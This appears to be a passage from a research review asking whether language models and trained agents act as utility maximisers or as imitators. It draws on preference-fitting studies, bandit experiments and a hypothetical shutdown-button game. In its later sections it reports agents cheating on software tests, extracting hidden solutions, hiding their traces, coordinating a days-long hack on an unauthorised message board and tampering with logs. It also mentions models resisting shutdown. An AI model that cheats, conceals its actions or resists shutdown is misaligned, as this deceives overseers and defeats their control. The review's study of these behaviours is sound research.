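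An agent that outplays everyone it learned from may therefore still be far from maximising utility. For the shutdown game, Raymond D proposed using a low temperature to make disconnection rarer. This could also remove many of the players' ordinary errors.

### Unprecedented requests and the shutdown button

None of these experiments gives the agent a rarely used action that prevents a shutdown, so the figures for the shutdown game are still predictions. However, one is relevant to the dispute between Raymond D and a commenter about what a network does when the operator asks for a score that no recorded player reached.

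Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a wall to the surface on which the point moves, and recorded a set of runs in which none from the agent's starting area reached the goal. Some runs went up from that area, and others started on the left and continued to the goal. An agent could succeed by going up and then following the path of the second group, but it had to respond to a request for a return that no recorded run had achieved from its starting area.

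RvS, which uses only the current situation, did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it also uses earlier steps. Every recorded run from that starting area had continued to the top of the surface, so the Decision Transformer went there too.

The researchers then added runs that went right from the starting area, away from the useful route, and RvS failed too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that RvS had reached the goal in the first version because it followed the recorded behaviour, which happened to go in a useful direction, and not because of the unprecedented request.

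A network that responded this way in the shutdown game would usually leave the button connected, even when the requested score required disconnecting it. This is some evidence against the commenter's expectation, but it comes from very small networks that had learned only about one surface. A large model that had also learned what shutdown buttons do might extrapolate differently.

A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could record players who disconnect the button in 0.1% of games, train a Decision Transformer on the recordings, and vary the chance of a shutdown. Under exact conditioning on success, the agent would disconnect in about 1% of games when the chance is 90%, and in half of them when it is 99.9%. A maximiser would disconnect every time. A thousand test games at each of these settings would easily distinguish the two. Detecting the tiny increase over plain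 imitation expected when the chance is 1% would take about 80 million games per agent. The researchers could then ask the agent for scores higher than any in the recordings.

The comparison should include a reinforcement learner that plays its own games, because offline reinforcement learners can also neglect rare actions. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, replacing an engine at high mileage is worth 4.31 and keeping it is worth 4.08, but the recordings contain no replacements at high mileage. The offline learner CQL estimates these values at −2.78 and 2.00, so it keeps the engine. CQL might also leave a shutdown button connected if the recordings contain no examples of disconnecting it, even though it was built to maximise return.

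## Tests of language models before and after reinforcement learning

In small games, researchers can calculate the best possible policy and measure how far an agent falls short of it. They cannot do this for a language model that discusses politics or repairs software, so they test whether the model's choices fit a utility function and whether it acts as a maximiser would when given a task. The clearest way to find out what reinforcement learning contributes would be to run the same test on one model before and after that training. Few studies do this, and most test only assistants that have had both predictive training and reinforcement learning.

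### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

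They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, each outcome $x$ has a utility that varies randomly around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation of the difference:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

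The model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the average utility of $x$ is 1 higher than that of $y$, and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

The fit is good if these numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. Across 23 models, the fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A over B, B over C and C over A. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. Larger models also came closer to rating a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its possible results.

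These results support the looser sense of maximising, in which behaviour fits some utility function. The fit is not trivial, because the utilities are assigned to the outcomes rather than to the letters "A" and "B". But answering "B" does not bring about outcome B, and under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, an agent scores zero for pursuing a utility it cannot affect. The choice test therefore shows that a model ranks outcomes consistently, not that it tries to bring about the ones it ranks higher.

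Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the network contains information about utility, but not that it searches for actions with high utility. A network that predicted people's opinions would need similar information.

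### Whose preferences are they?

A model that predicts one person's answers well would produce a consistent ranking if that person had one. Mazeika and colleagues provide evidence of this in an experiment on political bias. They told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, then fitted a utility function to each set of answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

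One network can therefore produce very different utility functions, depending on whom it is prompted to imitate. When the prompt doesn't name anyone, the test may measure the preferences of the assistant character that developers trained the model to play. Those preferences can still matter a great deal, because users mostly interact with that character.

Imitation can also change the default ranking. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model vote as people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the votes. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It named its own highest-rated option in 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6% before the training. The training used no reward, so a developer can give a model different preferences without reinforcement learning.

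*Utility Engineering* lists only chat models, so its trend with scale can't show whether the preferences come from predicting text or from later training. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pre-training matters, because the utilities of larger models are also more alike, and these models learn from overlapping text. Testing base models would check this directly.

### Order, indifference and mixed rankings

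The fitted utilities changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. The order of the options had a larger effect. When neither outcome was a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into even odds, and doing so improved the fit for many models.

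*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation with financial choices. When one option was better in both risk and return, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. Position decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the model's fitted utilities for the two options were equal. A maximiser can break ties by position without losing utility. The 14% is harder to interpret, because the model may also have valued some of those options nearly equally.

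Forcing a choice can also make a model express preferences it otherwise wouldn't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. "It depends" doesn't meet that condition, though it may only mean that the question left out something relevant. Developers may also have trained the models to avoid taking sides.

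A model's answers may also combine several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict models' choices better than a single ranking does, based on choices about populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. The experiment presented every pair of options in both orders, with varied wording and random labels, to remove the effects of presentation.

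We would expect a model that learned from many people to have several preference rankings. Suppose a third of the writers it imitates rank three outcomes A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that copied these frequencies would have circular preferences, even though each writer's preferences were consistent. *Utility Engineering* found a low rate of cycles, which suggests that circular preferences are rare in large assistants, at least for the outcomes tested. These models could still have several rankings, since rankings that mostly agree would produce few cycles.

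### Raising the stakes one step at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, varying the amount of whatever made the outcome desirable or undesirable. They call each set of seven a ladder. After using another language model to check the order of the versions, they kept 100 ladders.

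They compared every version with each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as a worse one. The model fails on that statement if this rate falls from any version to the next better one. For example, it would be inconsistent to prefer saving twenty species to saving ten, and saving ten to building a library, but building the library to saving twenty.

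On average across 16 model configurations, the rate never fell in 59.5% of cases. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So they could tell which version was better, but didn't always apply that ranking when comparing the versions with something else.

The result is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it first appears, because a ladder fails if even one of its six steps is reversed. If each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way or staying level, about 61% of ladders would pass. A utility function could therefore predict most individual choices even though many ladders contain a reversal. In a predictive test, Ajayi and colleagues found a useful signal in about 95% of ladders.

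The results count against a simple trend with model size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the middle GPT model may have benefited from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This is a conjecture, but imitation can in principle remove inconsistencies. Similarly, the chess model of Zhang and colleagues outplayed the players it imitated when low-temperature sampling removed their individual mistakes.

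Models were most consistent about saving lives and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. An imitator would behave this way, whereas random error would affect all subjects more evenly.

### One base model compared with its assistant

*Incoherent Values?* has the only one of these choice experiments that compares a base model with an assistant from the same family. The assistant's figures come from runs with reasoning switched off.

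| Measure | GLM-4.5 base model | GLM-4.5 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the rate never fell | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Closeness to a curve with no reversals ($R^2$) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Cases with a statistically significant trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues scored the two models differently, so later training may not fully explain why the assistant's preferences look far more consistent than the base model's in the first row. They used the probabilities that the base model gave to the possible answers, but counted the answers that the assistant generated at temperature zero.

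Any fall in probability from one version to the next counts as a failure, however small. An assistant that gives the same answer every time passes because its curve is flat, and a model that always preferred the unrelated statement would score 100%. A model whose seven probabilities differed only by random noise would pass about once in 5,040 cases, which is the chance that seven random numbers are in order.

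The measures in the other two rows are less sensitive to tiny reversals, and the base model does slightly better on them than the assistant. The base model's choices were harder to predict in Ajayi and colleagues' test on held-out data, but that test may also favour models that answer with near certainty. The comparison therefore suggests that the base model already had graded preferences. It doesn't show how much more consistent they became, or whether reinforcement learning was responsible, since the two models differ by everything the developers did after pre-training.

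### Working harder for a preferred outcome

If a model's preferences act as goals, it should do better work when good work can bring about the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven assistants. They first repeated the choice experiment with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which replicated the basic finding of *Utility Engineering*.

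They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome the model had ranked highly and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the outcome attached to either.

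Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways, to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice.

| First prompt compared with second | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well or not | 76.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding a harmful cause or naming no cause | 40.5% |

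The models' work did not reliably change when success would lead to an outcome they preferred. They had room to improve, since they did better when urged to do well. They also took account of what the sponsor would fund, since they did worse when winning would support something harmful. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so that result may reflect a learned aversion to helping with harm.

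This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals that drive all of a model's behaviour. It doesn't rule out other goals, including ones that appear only when a model acts over many steps. The models may also have treated the prize as fictional, and the study did not include the latest frontier models.

The effect of "world-class" is what we would expect from a predictor, because better writers produce better text. But the experiment doesn't clearly favour imitation over maximisation. People would presumably try harder if their essay could save 1,000 lives, so we might expect a faithful imitator to improve too.

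### Keeping beliefs separate from payoffs

An expected-utility maximiser has to estimate how likely each outcome is without letting its preferences affect the estimate. Someone who thinks rain is less likely because they have planned a picnic will make worse decisions about whether to bring an umbrella. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found a similar problem in six assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families. Introducing payoffs changed the assistants' stated probabilities by more than sampling noise could explain.

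Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, reduced the distortion. When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the paper's measure of the distortion fell from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. Fine-tuning with written reasoning also taught three of the larger models to apply the stated utilities correctly in more than 98% of questions with familiar framings.

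Developers had already trained the paper's "base" models to follow instructions, so its comparison isolates the effect of a later round of imitation, not reinforcement learning. The result fits the theory, since an imitator behaves like a maximiser if its examples come from one. More consistent decisions after fine-tuning are therefore not by themselves a sign of reinforcement learning.

### Calculating the best action and choosing another

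*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tests models before and after reinforcement learning more directly. Gemma 2 models played a bandit game with up to 20 buttons, each with a different average reward, and had 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better.

A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player then presses the highest-scoring button. Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as the best achievable play.

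They asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, while 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives this second figure as 64%).

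The model scored the buttons as a maximiser would, but didn't take the final step of choosing the one with the highest score. Its action was the next piece of text it produced, and nothing required that text to name the highest-scoring button. A short program that read the scores and pressed the highest-scoring button would have chosen correctly 87% of the time. Similarly, in the shutdown game, changing how a program turned the predictive model's predictions into actions was enough to produce a maximiser.

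The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to copy earlier presses. When one button appeared many times in the record, the model chose it again up to 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards. This resembles the imitator of Ortega and colleagues, for which each pull of an arm makes another pull of that arm more likely, whether or not it brings a reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the tendency comes from learning to predict text. However, the largest model copied the frequent button only 14% of the time, so increasing model size can remove most of this tendency without reinforcement learning in the game.

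### After reinforcement learning on the same game

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, chose a button and received the game's reward, with a penalty for answers that didn't name a valid button. A KL penalty kept them close to their original versions.

After training, both models came closer to the best achievable total. In games with ten buttons, the smaller model tried about 40% of the buttons before training and about half afterwards. It also became less likely to copy a frequent button. When a button had been repeated no more than ten times, the model chose the most frequent one 70% of the time before training and 35% afterwards.

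Training had a larger effect in tic-tac-toe. Against a random opponent, the smaller model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. It needed a list of legal moves to play this well, so some of its original weakness may have come from trouble with the rules.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can move a language model towards the optimal policy for a stated reward, but not that it produces a maximiser in general. After training, the smaller model still left about half of the buttons untried. With an added reward for trying a new button, it tried 70% of them, which suggests that the model had not learned enough about the value of exploring from the ordinary reward.

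Schmied and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between working out the best action and taking it. But they measured that gap in the largest model and used reinforcement learning only on the two smaller ones. Their main results show that the smaller models played better after this training, but the models could have improved without following their own calculations more often.

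Imitation did at least as well when the models had a good expert to copy. Schmied and colleagues trained the smaller model on 32,000 games played by UCB, and it then performed about as well as UCB. In the pricing experiments, imitators of a good seller outperformed methods built to maximise. High reward in a task is therefore weak evidence about how developers trained the agent.

### Cheating to raise a score

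Outside the laboratory, the clearest signs of maximising come from agents that break a test's rules to get a higher score. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software for running agents.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. According to R&D World, OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges cases of cheating and invented research results.

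METR normally summarises performance as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure reliable. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so the second figure is far beyond the range tested, and it suggests that cheating often succeeded on long tasks.

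Reinforcement learning would explain this pattern if training rewarded successful cheating. Each round of retraining on successes would then make cheating more common, as with the shutdown button, and the increase would be fastest on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed. Policy-gradient learning should favour cheating for the same reason, because its update matches the first step of training a model to imitate its own successes.

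A model can also cheat because it is imitating people who cheat. Its training text includes many descriptions of people gaming tests, exploiting software bugs and hiding the evidence. Once an agent has cheated early in a task, a predictive model may assign a higher probability to further cheating, because the record now looks like the work of a cheat. METR lists access to the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, but not to a version from before reinforcement learning, so its evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's published account.

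### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents appeared to pursue a score together. They used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' actions.

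Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

This behaviour is much closer to goal pursuit than choosing between two sentences is. The agents kept working towards a result, took many intermediate steps and responded to obstacles. An observer who assumed that they wanted the scorer's approval could have predicted a lot of what they did, which is the kind of evidence that MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses. But it doesn't show that they would have pursued a high score in every situation, or that they chose the best available way to get one.

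The shared board also makes the incident hard to interpret. Each agent could read what others had written, so an agent that simply continued the pattern would do what the others did, even without an independent desire for a higher score. A maximiser would also use good ideas from the board. To tell imitators from maximisers, researchers could give copies of the same agent a board on which others recommend a plan that clearly lowers the score. An imitator might follow the plan, but a maximiser would not.

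A comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that noticed another agent uploading malicious datasets, judged this wrong and refused to take part. If it ran the same model as the others, then the model did not always put a higher score above everything else, and its behaviour depended partly on what each copy had read and how it had reasoned about it.

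Researchers have also reported that some language models resist shutdown in tests, but a model could do this by imitating people's wish to survive or by maximising a reward.

### Separating the effects of training

Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A newer assistant may have more parameters, different training text, more examples of good answers and more reinforcement learning than an older one. Its developers may also have trained it on outputs from an earlier model that was trained with reinforcement learning. Even a model trained only to predict text could have learned to imitate a maximiser from such outputs.

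The test methods can also differ, because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions and researchers often have to give it examples in the prompt or read its probabilities instead of its replies. A change in scoring can produce a large apparent change in preferences, as the GLM comparison shows. The best comparison would use the same tasks and scoring rule for every version of a model and report how the results vary with the prompt.

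Developers could train two copies of one base model, one to imitate successful runs that people had checked for cheating, and the other by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They would test both at similar levels of skill, in tasks where cheating is possible but initially rare. If only the copy trained by reinforcement learning cheated more as the benefit of cheating grew, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible. Testing both copies at several points during training would show when the behaviour appeared.

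According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of real incidents to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and outside researchers would need deep access to the developer's records.
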